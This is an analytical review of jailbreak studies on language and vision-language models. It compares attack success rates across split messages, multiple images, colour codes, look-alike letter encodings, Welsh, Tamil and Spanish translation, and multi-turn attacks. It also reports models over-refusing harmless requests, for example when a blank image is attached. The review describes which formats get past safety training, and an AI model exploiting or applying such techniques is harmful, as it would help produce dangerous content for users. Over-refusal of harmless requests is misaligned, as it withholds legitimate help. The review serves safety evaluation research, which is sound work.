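With coded replies, splitting the request made three models less safe and two safer. With Welsh replies, it lowered the success rate for all five and halved the average. So the small overall advantage for multi-message attacks, which came from tests with coded or ordinary English replies, doesn't extend to the other two languages. GPT-4's success rate changed the most, from 58% to 4%. The model may have refused more often when the request came in pieces, or it may have failed to connect them, and both would score zero. The figures for Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus are also rough, with standard errors between 3 and 8 percentage points, which suggest that the researchers tested each model on a few dozen prompts in most conditions.

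### One image or several

The image results show larger differences. Broomfield and colleagues report average success rates of 16.4% for one image and 28.4% for several, but these averages cover different formats. The first matches the average for white and coloured backgrounds only, while the second also includes the colour code, which was the most successful format for some models. The averages are 17.2% and 28.4% if both include the code, and 16.4% and 24.7% if neither does. Jailbreaks with several images still succeed more often on average, by 8 to 11 percentage points instead of 12.

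In the next table, each pair again gives the success rate for one image and then for several.

| Model | Plain text | White background | Coloured background | Colour code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 10% → 27% | 17% → 25% | 6% → 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 0% → 25% | 1% → 25% | 9% → 1% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% → 37% | 4% → 38% | 24% → 50% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 3% → 2% | 0% → 4% | 21% → 46% |
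| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 72% → 30% | 28% → 30% | 42% → 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 23% → 26% | 26% → 27% | 11% → 24% |

Splitting the image raised the success rate in 15 of the 18 comparisons, although four of the rises were only one to four points. One of the three falls was a single point. The other two were larger, and a developer would not have expected them from the averages. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 72% of the requests when the words were on a single white image and 30% when they were spread over several. With the colour code, the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9% to 1%, although with typographic images it rose from almost zero to 25%.

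Sampling error cannot explain a 42-point fall for Gemini 1.5 Flash when the reported standard errors are about two points. A repeat baseline matters less here than for Claude 3 Opus, because luck can make different requests succeed in two formats but would rarely make one format succeed more than twice as often across hundreds of requests. The success rates also imply that at least 58% of the requests that worked as one image (42 of every 72) failed over several images, even if every request that worked over several also worked as one.

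The fall for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less certain. The study also reports an average StrongREJECT score of 0.00 for this model on single colour-coded images, with a standard deviation of 0.00. The lowest possible score above zero is 0.125, so if 9% of requests had scored at least that even once in three runs, the standard deviation should have rounded to at least 0.01. Either the 9% or the average score seems to be wrong.

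Changing only the background colour also had a large effect on one model. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 72% of the requests when the words were on a single white image and 28% when that image was coloured. GPT-4o's rate fell from 13% to 4%, while Claude 3 Haiku's rose from 10% to 17%. When the words were spread over several images, the colour changed no model's rate by more than two percentage points. A background colour is very unlikely to change what a request means, so this is one of the cleanest comparisons in the study. However, it doesn't show whether the colour made Gemini 1.5 Flash more cautious or just made the words harder to read.

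Comparisons with plain text are harder to interpret because the image prompts included extra instructions on how to combine the images and what kind of answer to give, while the plain-text versions appear to have been bare requests. The average success rate for plain text was about 4%, far below the rate for images, but some of the difference could come from the instructions, as with the encoded prompts that Wei and colleagues tested. Broomfield and colleagues did not test plain text with those instructions added.

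### Welsh and Tamil

Earlier research had found that models were easier to jailbreak in languages with less training data, and the new results only partly agree. In plain text, the average success rate was about 8% in Welsh and 9% in Tamil, compared with 4% in English. The rate rose from 1% in English to 6% in Welsh and 18% in Tamil for Claude 3 Haiku, and from 9% to 18% and 28% for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o was easier to jailbreak in Welsh, at 24%, but not in Tamil. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed, and the two Gemini models gave no harmful answers in either language.

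These rates are less precise than the English ones. They are all multiples of 2%, and their standard errors are consistent with a sample of about 50 requests rather than 500. At that sample size, 6% and 10% differ by two requests.

With images, the ranking of languages reversed. Requests in Welsh and Tamil succeeded 8.58% of the time, compared with 22.35% for the matching English ones. This lower rate is hardly evidence that the models were safer in Welsh and Tamil, because they seem to have understood few of the requests. The researchers gave another model, GPT-4o mini, the original English instruction and asked it to judge whether each reply showed a proper understanding of it. By this measure, the models understood 44.82% of the Welsh and Tamil instructions in text but only 2.83% of those in images.

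The Gemini results in plain text are better evidence that refusals carried over. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro understood between 51% and 63% of the Welsh and Tamil instructions and answered none of the harmful requests that the researchers scored. Poor comprehension therefore can't fully explain the result, though Google may also have trained the models to refuse in those languages.

The comprehension check is also flawed. The judge counted a refusal as understanding if it described the request correctly, but not if it described something else. It is less clear how the judge treated a bare "I can't help with that". If it usually counted such replies as failures to understand, the true comprehension rates would be higher than reported, particularly for models that refuse without explanation.

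One result also suggests that the success and comprehension scores are inconsistent. GPT-4o had a success rate of 86% on Welsh requests in a single image, by far the highest in either language, yet the judge found that it had understood only 3.6% of them. The two figures seem to be based on different numbers of requests, but that could hardly explain the gap. Perhaps GPT-4o's answers were related to the harmful topic but didn't do what was asked, and StrongREJECT scored them slightly above zero. Or the comprehension judge may have been too strict. Without this result, the average success rate for Welsh and Tamil images falls from 8.6% to 5.2%.

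### Refusals of harmless requests

Jailbreaks succeeded least often against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in several image formats, partly because it refused many requests, including harmless ones. Broomfield and colleagues wrote 90 harmless everyday requests, such as drafting a thank-you letter, and presented each both over several coloured images and in the colour code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69.44% of these 180 prompts. GPT-4o refused only 12.78%, but it also answered far more harmful prompts than Claude did.

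The table compares refusals of harmless requests with results for harmful requests in the same two formats. The last column is a rough version of the harm gap, calculated as the share of harmful requests that did not succeed minus the refusal rate for harmless requests.

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Approximate harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0% | 69.4% | 18 points |
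| GPT-4o mini | 25.0% | 64.4% | 11 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.5% | 23.3% | 51 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 26.5% | 47.2% | 26 points |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 12.8% | 43 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63.5% | 23.9% | 13 points |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks the safest by success rate alone, and GPT-4o looks worse than every model except Gemini 1.5 Flash. But Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o were the best at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as measured by the approximate harm gap, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much worse. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro had almost the same success rate on harmful requests, but GPT-4o mini refused nearly three times as many harmless ones.

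The gap is approximate because a harmful request that did not succeed may have been one the model couldn't read, rather than one it refused. The researchers also ran the harmful prompts three times and the harmless ones once, which gave models more chances to fail on the harmful prompts. The 63.5% for Gemini 1.5 Flash is also probably too high. For the other five models, the figure equals the average of the two formats in the image results, but for Gemini 1.5 Flash that average is 48.5%. Using 48.5% would raise the gap to 28 points.

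Among the six models, those that gave fewer harmful answers tended to refuse more harmless requests. Broomfield and colleagues call the correlation of −0.70 strong, but with only six models its *p*-value is 0.12. They suggest that the refusals come from safety training that included many examples of codes, which taught the models to treat codes themselves as suspicious. This is plausible for the colour code, but the test can't confirm it, because they didn't measure how often the same models refused the same harmless requests in plain English.

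### Does defending one format protect the others?

Broomfield and colleagues conclude that defending against one of these structures "is no guarantee of defending against the rest". One counterexample is enough to support this modest claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered at most 1% of the harmful requests in plain text or in a single typographic image, but 25% when the words were spread over several images. A developer who tested only the first two formats would have missed this weakness.

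The lenient cut-off makes the difference look larger, but there would still be a difference under a stricter one. For several coloured images, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.27. With that average, the standard deviation could have been at most √(0.1 × 0.4), or 0.20, if no score had been above 0.5. Some answers must therefore have scored above 0.5, and the same reasoning shows that they made up more than 5% of the total. For a single coloured image the average rounds to zero, so fewer than 1% of the scores can have been above 0.5. Gemini 1.5 Flash's scores would also still show a fall under a stricter cut-off. At least 22% of its scores for a single white image must have been above 0.5, compared with at most 17% for several.

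On white backgrounds, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 13% for one image to 37% for several, but its average score rose only from 0.10 to 0.13, so there might be little real difference between the two. Either the extra successes were mostly vague answers, or GPT-4o complied in only one run out of three and refused in the others. A developer would want to know which, because a model that sometimes gives full instructions is a more serious problem than one that always gives a useless outline.

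Another problem is that prompts the model can't read score zero, just as refused prompts do, so some of the apparent defences may only be failures to read. The practical warning still holds, because a low score in one format wouldn't predict the score in another. But the case that safety training failed to carry over is weaker, because making it requires a format in which the model understood the request and refused it. The researchers report comprehension for the conversation prompts and for Welsh and Tamil, but not for English images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could certainly read plain English, so its refusals there were real, but the plain-text prompts lacked the extra instructions. Comparing one image with several is fairer, but it is not known how well the model read them.

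The experiment also can't distinguish transfer from direct training, because it compares finished models. *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize* (2026) tests this more directly with word games, and reports that defences trained on one game failed on slight variations of it.

Newer models still show large differences in attack success between one message and several, though the attacks compared were less carefully matched. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports that the success rate rose from 2.19% in one message to 11.16% over several for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. It fell for all three Amazon Nova models tested. The multi-message attacks were iterative, so the attacker could probably adapt to the model's replies as well as split up the request, and the figures combine both effects.

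## Evidence from encoded text and from conversations

Broomfield and colleagues found that some models refused many harmless requests in code, but they did not measure how often those models refused the same requests in plain English. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported a test that included this baseline. They tested four small open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Tülu 3, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model received 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes. Every request appeared as plain text, as plain text inside a template that labels it as encoded, and as encoded text inside the same template.

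The main encoding swaps some letters for near-identical ones from another alphabet. A person can still read the text easily, but the model receives different characters. The four models could restore the original text 88% to 98% of the time, so the results that follow are mostly not because the models couldn't read it.

### Refusing harmful and harmless requests alike

The table gives refusal rates and the harm gap (the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones), first for plain text and then for the encoded version. The spread is the difference between the highest and lowest values across models.

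| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.92 → 0.99 | 0.10 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.11 → 0.30 | 0.81 → 0.61 |
| Tülu 3 | 0.95 → 0.93 | 0.16 → 0.48 | 0.79 → 0.45 |
| Mistral | 0.38 → 0.91 | 0.01 → 0.63 | 0.37 → 0.28 |
| Spread | 0.57 → 0.08 | 0.15 → 0.69 | |

A tester who sent only the encoded harmful requests would conclude that all four models were safe and similar. The models' refusal rates for harmful requests differed by up to 0.57 in plain text, but by only 0.08 under the encoding. Zhang and colleagues estimate that four identical models would typically differ by 0.04 through chance alone, so the remaining difference is barely detectable. For harmless requests, the encoding increased the spread in refusal rates from 0.15 to 0.69. Llama refused 99 of the 100 encoded harmful requests and 99 of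 the 100 encoded harmless ones, so its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful. Qwen kept most of its ability to tell the two kinds apart.

Mistral refused far more requests of both kinds in the encoding than in plain text. Its refusals rose from 38 to 91 for harmful requests and from 1 to 63 for harmless ones, so the harmful requests alone would give a misleading impression of a large improvement in safety. The harm gap fell by 0.09, with a confidence interval that includes zero, so the encoding may have had little effect on Mistral's already poor ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The harm gap clearly fell for the other three models.

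These refusals include answers that merely repeated the request or were irrelevant to it, because the judge had instructions to count both as refusals. Two AI annotators checked a sample and put 63% and 49% of the judge's "refusals" in those categories. Repetition does not explain Llama's result, because its harm gap stayed within 0.002 of zero when Zhang and colleagues dropped the answers that repeated the input, but irrelevant answers may explain some of it. The encoded refusal rates are therefore best read as the share of requests that got no real answer, either because the model declined or because it failed to follow the task.

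Differences in reading ability do not explain the harm gaps either. Three of the models restored harmful and harmless requests at rates within two percentage points of each other. Tülu restored 88% of the harmful requests and 78% of the harmless ones, but that difference is too small to produce a harm gap of 0.45.

With look-alike letters, the four small models withheld answers to harmful requests about as often as in plain text, or more often, but their distinction between harmful and harmless requests did not carry over. Wei and colleagues saw a different failure in GPT-4, which answered more harmful requests once they were encoded. None of the four small models could read the encoding used in that test.

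### How much of the loss comes from the template

Zhang and colleagues tested the template-only condition in a new run, so the plain and encoded figures differ slightly from those above. Each row lists the figures for plain text, the template alone, and the template with encoded text, in that order.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.10 → 0.83 → 0.99 | 0.83 → 0.16 → −0.01 |
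| Qwen2.5 | 0.11 → 0.12 → 0.33 | 0.82 → 0.80 → 0.55 |
| Tülu 3 | 0.16 → 0.46 → 0.50 | 0.80 → 0.52 → 0.43 |
| Mistral | 0.01 → 0.12 → 0.64 | 0.36 → 0.48 → 0.27 |

Llama lost most of its harm gap because of the template sentence placed before each request, even when the request was in ordinary English. With that sentence in place, it refused 83 of 100 harmless requests. Tülu showed a similar pattern. For Qwen, the template made almost no difference, and the altered letters caused the whole loss. For Mistral, the template widened the gap by 0.12 and the altered letters narrowed it by 0.21, so the net loss was only 0.09.

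A developer would need to know which of these is happening, because the remedies differ. If a model has learned to treat any mention of encoding as a sign of harm, adding harmless examples that mention encoding to its training data might help. Those examples would do little for a model that fails to recognize harmful requests when the characters change. The separation is only approximate. In the template-only condition, the prompt says the request is encoded when it isn't, and a model might react to that mismatch as well as to the wording. Mistral also repeated the request back in 38% of its answers in this condition, and the judge counted those as refusals.

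### A second encoding with different results

Zhang and colleagues screened six other encodings and kept one that more than one model could read, a decorative bold alphabet. Mistral could not read it and appeared to refuse everything. Results for the other three models differed from those for the look-alike letters.

| Model | Look-alike letters: harmful / harmless refused (gap) | Bold letters: harmful / harmless refused (gap) |
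|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.99 / 0.99 (0.00) | 0.59 / 0.41 (0.18) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.92 / 0.33 (0.59) | 0.86 / 0.09 (0.77) |
| Tülu 3 | 0.93 / 0.51 (0.42) | 0.44 / 0.06 (0.38) |

Llama completely failed to distinguish harmful from harmless requests in only one encoding. With bold letters it kept a small harm gap, but it refused only 59 of the 100 harmful requests, compared with 92 in plain text. Qwen did nearly as well with bold letters as in plain text.

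Tülu had almost the same harm gap in both encodings, but the errors differed. With look-alike letters, it refused half of the harmless requests and nearly all of the harmful ones. With bold letters, it refused hardly any harmless requests but failed to refuse 56 of the harmful ones, compared with about 4 in plain text. Mismatched generalisation predicts the bold-letter pattern.

The results for bold letters also limit the argument against testing only with harmful requests. Among the three models that could read bold letters, refusal rates for harmful requests ranged from 0.44 to 0.86, easily wide enough to tell the models apart. The rates became nearly identical under look-alike letters, where every model was already close to refusing everything. Zhang and colleagues therefore could not determine whether that encoding made the models behave alike or whether their rates were just too close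 to the maximum to show a difference.

### Three stages of training

Differences between the four models could come from their data, their training methods or many other factors. Tülu 3 allows a cleaner comparison because its developers started from one pretrained Llama model and released a version after each of three training stages. The first stage trains the model on example answers, the second on pairs of better and worse answers, and the third on tasks whose results a program can check. Zhang and colleagues tested all three versions with the look-alike letters.

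| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: harmful / harmless refused | 1.00 / 0.45 | 0.96 / 0.17 | 0.96 / 0.16 |
| Plain: harm gap | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Encoded: harmful / harmless refused | 0.99 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.61 | 0.94 / 0.48 |
| Encoded: harm gap | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Shortfall | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Later training improved the model in both formats, mainly by reducing refusals of harmless requests. Tülu's developers had added harmless examples for this purpose. The harm gap rose by 0.26 on encoded text (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.38), so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. But the gap also rose by 0.25 on plain text, so the model's performance on encoded text remained about as far behind its performance on plain text as before.

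Whether the encoded format caught up depends on how the gaps are compared. The difference between the plain-text and encoded gaps hardly changed, from 0.35 to 0.34, but the encoded gap grew from 36% of the plain-text gap to 58%. A developer might reasonably care more about the percentage, because it shows that the model retained a larger share of its ability to tell requests apart when they were encoded. Nearly all the improvement in plain text came in the second stage, while most of the improvement in the encoded format came in the third, when plain text barely changed. With 100 requests per condition, that pattern could be partly noise, but it fits poorly with the idea that the model learned the same thing in both formats at the same time.

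In an earlier version of the analysis, which lacked the plain-text figures, Zhang and colleagues found that refusals of encoded harmless requests fell from stage to stage. They concluded that training was improving responses to the encoded format in particular, but withdrew the claim after finding a similar fall in plain text. The harm gap rose by 0.30 and 0.36 for two other encodings, but many of those answers just repeated the input, and four of the six results failed the researchers' own check for this.

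All of this evidence comes from four small open models, and only the look-alike letters passed every check on all four. The researchers chose their cut-offs using the same 200 requests they reported results for, and they estimate that the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is about 0.15. They make no claim about frontier models, which can read many more encodings and may have had more safety training on those encodings.

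### Dividing a text and writing a conversation

Studies of conversations rarely isolate the format this well. Broomfield and colleagues did so by dividing a fixed text into messages, which had a small and inconsistent effect. Most other researchers let the text change too. Some write the conversation in advance, and others use an attacker, usually another language model, that sees each reply before writing the next message. When such a conversation succeeds and a single message fails, the cause could be the division into turns, better wording, feedback from the replies or a larger number of attempts.

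Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, tried to separate some of these causes. They took five published attacks that respond to the model's replies and rebuilt each from interchangeable parts. One part writes the messages, another rewrites a message that failed, and a control policy decides whether to continue, retry, start again or stop. This let them use the same judge and the same search budget (the number of exchanges and retries) for every attack.

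The table gives success rates against GPT-5 on 159 harmful requests. Under the original settings, an attack could use up to 50 exchanges and its own judge. The limited budget allowed ten exchanges and no fresh starts. Strict judging required three judges to agree that the attack had succeeded.

| Attack | Original settings | Limited budget | Strict judging | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
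| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |

The attack that looked strongest, with a success rate of 81.1%, succeeded 11.3% of the time under equal conditions. Foot-in-the-Door's success rate fell little when its budget shrank, but it lost almost all of its successes under stricter judging. Crescendo had looked weakest against GPT-5, but under equal conditions it came second against that model and first against the other three. Anyone who used the original figures to measure how badly safety training fails in conversation would have misjudged both the size of the problem and its source.

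Zhang, Wei and colleagues started from Crescendo and replaced one part at a time, keeping budget and judging equal. Changing the part that writes the messages had the largest effect, and using another attack's version lowered success substantially. Changing the rewriting step or the control policy had a moderate effect. The two attacks that did best under equal conditions both write each message after seeing the previous reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance. This suggests that feedback helps, though the attacks differ in other ways too.

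The study also compared two ways of adding variety: using a prepared set of different strategies, and running the same strategy repeatedly with random variation. After enough runs, both reached similar success rates, so some of the success that looks like the result of ingenuity may come from repeated attempts. However, because all five attacks use several messages, the study can't show whether an attacker with the same budget would do worse if limited to revising a single message.

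### When the conversation is written in advance

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares conversations with single messages. Its benchmark has 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six messages, covering 2,665 harmful aims. A separate program wrote one-message attacks for the same aims. The conversations succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of messages. In the five categories of harm where single messages did worst, six-message conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8%. Feedback can't explain the advantage, because the scripts don't change in response to replies.

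This test compares two sets of prompts as much as two formats, because different programs wrote the single messages and the conversations, and their text differed. Song and colleagues also built the benchmark from conversations that had succeeded against several models, but did not filter the single messages this way. Choosing the categories where single messages did worst also favours the conversations, since some of those low scores will have been due to chance and would not recur in a second test.

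Making more attempts affected the success rate as much as adding more messages. When GPT-4o mini judged the answers, the conversations succeeded against a small DeepSeek model 26.6% of the time on the first try and 77.9% of the time within ten tries. The choice of judge mattered just as much, since the first-try rate was 83.3% when Llama Guard was the judge. Human ratings of that model's answers matched Llama Guard's far more often than GPT-4o mini's, but Llama Guard also flagged 60% of the answers that people considered harmless, so neither judge gives a reliable rate here.

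*One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence against this apparent advantage for conversations. It found that jailbreak conversations already known to work could succeed at least as often when combined into one message, though not with every model.

These findings are compatible because each comparison changes something different. The evidence doesn't show that splitting a fixed text into turns reliably makes it more dangerous, or that joining the turns reliably makes it less so. If the turns themselves had a large effect, it should show both. These attacks probably work mostly because of their wording and the number of chances to find wording that works. The turns probably contribute less, and less predictably. A conversation with feedback is a good way to find effective wording, but that wording may then work without the conversation.

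That explanation is still partly a guess. Folding a conversation removes the model's own earlier replies, so the two versions aren't fully equivalent, and starting from conversations that had worked shows what is possible rather than what is typical. A better test would give the same adaptive attacker the same number of attempts when it can hold a conversation as when it can only revise a single opening message.

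### Matched comparisons between languages

Translation is easier to control in experiments than conversation. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts the best-known early result. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English prompts into languages with little training data, and the share that got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%.

*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) compares jailbreaks in American English and Mexican Spanish. Experienced testers wrote 363 jailbreak scenarios in English, two native speakers translated them, and a third checked the translations. Nine people per language then rated the replies for harm on a five-point scale, and any rating above the lowest counted as a successful jailbreak. The table shows the text-only results.

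| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 10.5% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 33.3% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 36.4% |
| Average | 28.8% | 23.1% |

The models were safer in Spanish on average, but the average doesn't describe any of them well. From English to Spanish, Pixtral's rate fell by 22 points, Qwen's rose by six and Claude's hardly changed. Pixtral was the most vulnerable model in English, and Qwen was the most vulnerable in Spanish. Different people rated the two languages, so some of the average difference could be due to the Mexican raters being more lenient. But leniency alone could not explain why Qwen's rate rose, because it would lower every model's rate.

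Role-play attacks were much less effective in Spanish than in English. Ford and colleagues say this is because safety training teaches models to recognise manipulative language in English but not in Spanish. That explanation seems to predict the opposite result, since a model that failed to recognise the manipulation should have been easier to jailbreak.

*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, that the two small models it tested were worse at following elaborate role play in other languages, not safer. Translating long adversarial prompts into Bengali raised refusals by 27.8 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 41.1 for Qwen2.5 7B. The answers that were not refusals were also less harmful outside English, scoring 51 instead of 73 out of 100 for Llama and 55 instead of 73 for Qwen. A judge found that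 99.7% of the translations kept the original intent. A limit on reply length also cut off more of the non-English answers, which lowered their scores.

When harmful requests are direct, with no role play or other persuasion, models show the more familiar weakness of refusing less often after translation. *LSR* (2026) sent matched harmful prompts in English and four West African languages, and refusals fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55%. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) also measured refusals of harmless requests, as a necessary control. In languages with less training data, models refused fewer harmful requests and still answered harmless ones. Translation can therefore help or hinder an attacker, depending on whether the original prompt relies on the model following elaborate instructions well.

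A model can refuse less often without giving more harmful answers. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares 100 prompts in English and Somali, therefore reports a gap in explicit refusals and not a rate of harmful compliance. Similarly, not every harmless answer is a refusal. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined the non-harmful answers of models that use tools. For models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, 70.1% of these answers were real refusals in English, compared with 23.3% to 60.8% in six other languages. Many of the rest were failures to produce a usable answer, and a more capable successor might not fail in this way. For the commercial models, refusals made up between 65.6% and 92.2% of non-harmful answers in every language.

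Translating a whole prompt also doesn't show which part of the request matters. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, divided each of 190 harmful requests into an instruction and the content it asks about, and translated one or the other into Chinese or Spanish. For a harmless request such as "Write instructions for baking bread without yeast", one version would have "Write instructions" in Spanish and the other "baking bread without yeast". Both versions mix English and Spanish and mean the same thing.

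Mistral Small 4's refusal rate differed by 13.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 18.9) depending on which part was in Spanish. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, three of the four differences were about five points, and none remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. GPT-5.4-mini's refusal rate changed by less than two points in either language. The two parts differ in length, so the amount of translated text changed along with its role.

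## Evidence from adding images to a request

A request is still text after it has been encoded, split over several messages or translated. Vision-language models also accept images, so a user can change the format in three more ways, which are easy to confuse. The user can put the request in the image, for example by photographing the handwritten question "How do I bake bread without yeast?" The model has to read the words in the picture before it can judge the request. The user can instead add an image that carries part of the meaning, such as a photo of a flat loaf with the typed question "How do I make this?" The model has to combine the two to work out the request. Or the user can type the whole question and attach a blank white rectangle, which adds no meaning.

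Studies of adding images to requests seem to disagree. Models often answer harmful requests when some of the content is in images, but some models refuse far more requests when the image is blank.

### Images that carry some or all of the request

A harmful request can be more likely to succeed when it is encoded in images than in comparable text. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026), Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues found that a visual encoding had a success rate of 40.9% against Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 10.7% for its textual counterpart. They counted a request as successful if any of five attempts worked, so the rates for a single attempt were probably much lower.

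Recent studies mostly find that requests with several images are more dangerous than requests with one. In *The Side Effects of Being Smart*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) made a one-image and a several-image version of 546 harmful questions. Against GPT-4o, 19.4% of the one-image versions succeeded, compared with 65.2% of the several-image versions. For the other four models in the comparison, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose by 25 to 45 percentage points.

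This comparison favours the versions with several images. Chen and colleagues kept a version with several images only if it had drawn a harmful answer from a small test model, and they describe no similar filter for the single images. They also picked the five models because requests with several images had high success rates against them. The two versions differed in wording and pictures as well as number of images. Broomfield and colleagues put the same words in one image or several and found an average difference of only 8 to 11 points.

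*Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) avoids the difference in content by testing the same harmful picture whole and split into parts. Attacks with the whole picture succeeded least often overall against four recent models, including GPT-5.2.

Newer models can respond much more safely to requests with several images. On Chen and colleagues' full set of 2,676 requests, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 69.6% and GPT-5.1 to 15.3%. GPT-5.1's safe responses rarely came from misunderstanding the request. A judge classed 87% of them as refusals that explained the harm and fewer than 1% as misunderstandings. For LLaVA-1.5, an older model designed for single images, 47% of the safe responses were misunderstandings.

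### The same text with and without a blank image

When an image carries part of a request, the model's response depends on both its safety training and how well it reads the image. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, removed the second factor by sending models the same text with and without a plain white image. The image file was identical for every request, so it contained no information about any particular one. The researchers used no guardrail of their own, ran both versions in the same batch, and compared the results request by request with McNemar's test.

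The study used three sets of 100 harmless requests. The neutral set has ordinary instructions. The borderline set, from the OR-Bench benchmark, has requests that sound harmful but aren't. The third set has the harmless requests from JailbreakBench. The researchers also sent 100 harmful requests from OR-Bench. The table gives results for text alone, then for the same text with the blank image.

| Model | Neutral: refused | Borderline: refused | JailbreakBench harmless: refused | Harmful: answered |
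|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 3% → 36% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 4% → 19% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 45% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 11% → 18% | 14% → 13% |

With the blank image, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more than half of the borderline requests, although it had answered most of them without the image. Its refusal rate for neutral requests did not change. GPT-4o mini showed the same pattern, while the image had almost no effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused noticeably more neutral requests. Zhang, Feng and colleagues describe this as a shift in the threshold for refusal. A small shift affects requests that the model was already close to refusing, but not a request for a bread recipe.

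The shift also lowered the success rate for harmful requests in three models, by 18 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 5 for GPT-4o mini, although this last fall could be due to chance (*p* = 0.063). But the models became worse at telling the two kinds of OR-Bench request apart. The approximate harm gap, calculated the same way as for Broomfield and colleagues' image tests, fell from 70 points to 37 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 82 to 53 for GPT-4o mini and from 78 to 61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

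Whether the added safety is worth the extra refusals depends on how common harmful requests are. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 received 10,000 requests with blank images, 100 of them harmful and 9,900 borderline, then at the measured rates the images would prevent 18 harmful answers and cause about 5,050 extra refusals. That is roughly 280 extra refusals for each harmful answer prevented, the same ratio Zhang, Feng and colleagues give for traffic that is 1% harmful. But their calculation treats every harmless request as borderline. Most real requests are probably closer to the neutral set, where Claude's refusals did not rise, so the actual ratio should be lower.

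The first borderline sample covered only deception and harassment, because it used the first 100 requests in OR-Bench, which lists them by category. The researchers therefore repeated the test on the three affected models with 30 requests from each of ten categories. Refusal rates rose by 52 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 36 for GPT-4o mini and 35 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They rose in every category for every model, and 26 of the 30 increases remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Claude's refusal rate for harmless requests in the deception category rose from 6.7% to 86.7%.

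In 158 of Claude's 300 pairs, the response changed from an answer to a refusal when the image was attached. It changed the other way in only one pair, so chance cannot explain the difference.

Errors by the judge are harder to exclude, because an attached image might change an answer's style so that it looks more like a refusal. Two other AI judges gave similar results. In a related experiment with human labels, the main judge overcounted refusals by 4.1 points for text and 7.8 points for images. The difference of 3.8 points has a 95% confidence interval from −8.3 to 15.9. Bias at the top of that range could not explain Claude's 51-point rise, but it could account for much of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's 23-point rise.

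### Which image, what instruction and which server?

Zhang, Feng and colleagues also attached a line drawing of a rabbit, in case the effect was specific to the blank white image. Compared with text alone, the drawing raised refusals of borderline requests from 10% to 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 13% to 44% for GPT-4o mini and from 11% to 63% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In the same test, the blank image led to similar refusal rates for the first two models, but raised the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only to 34%.

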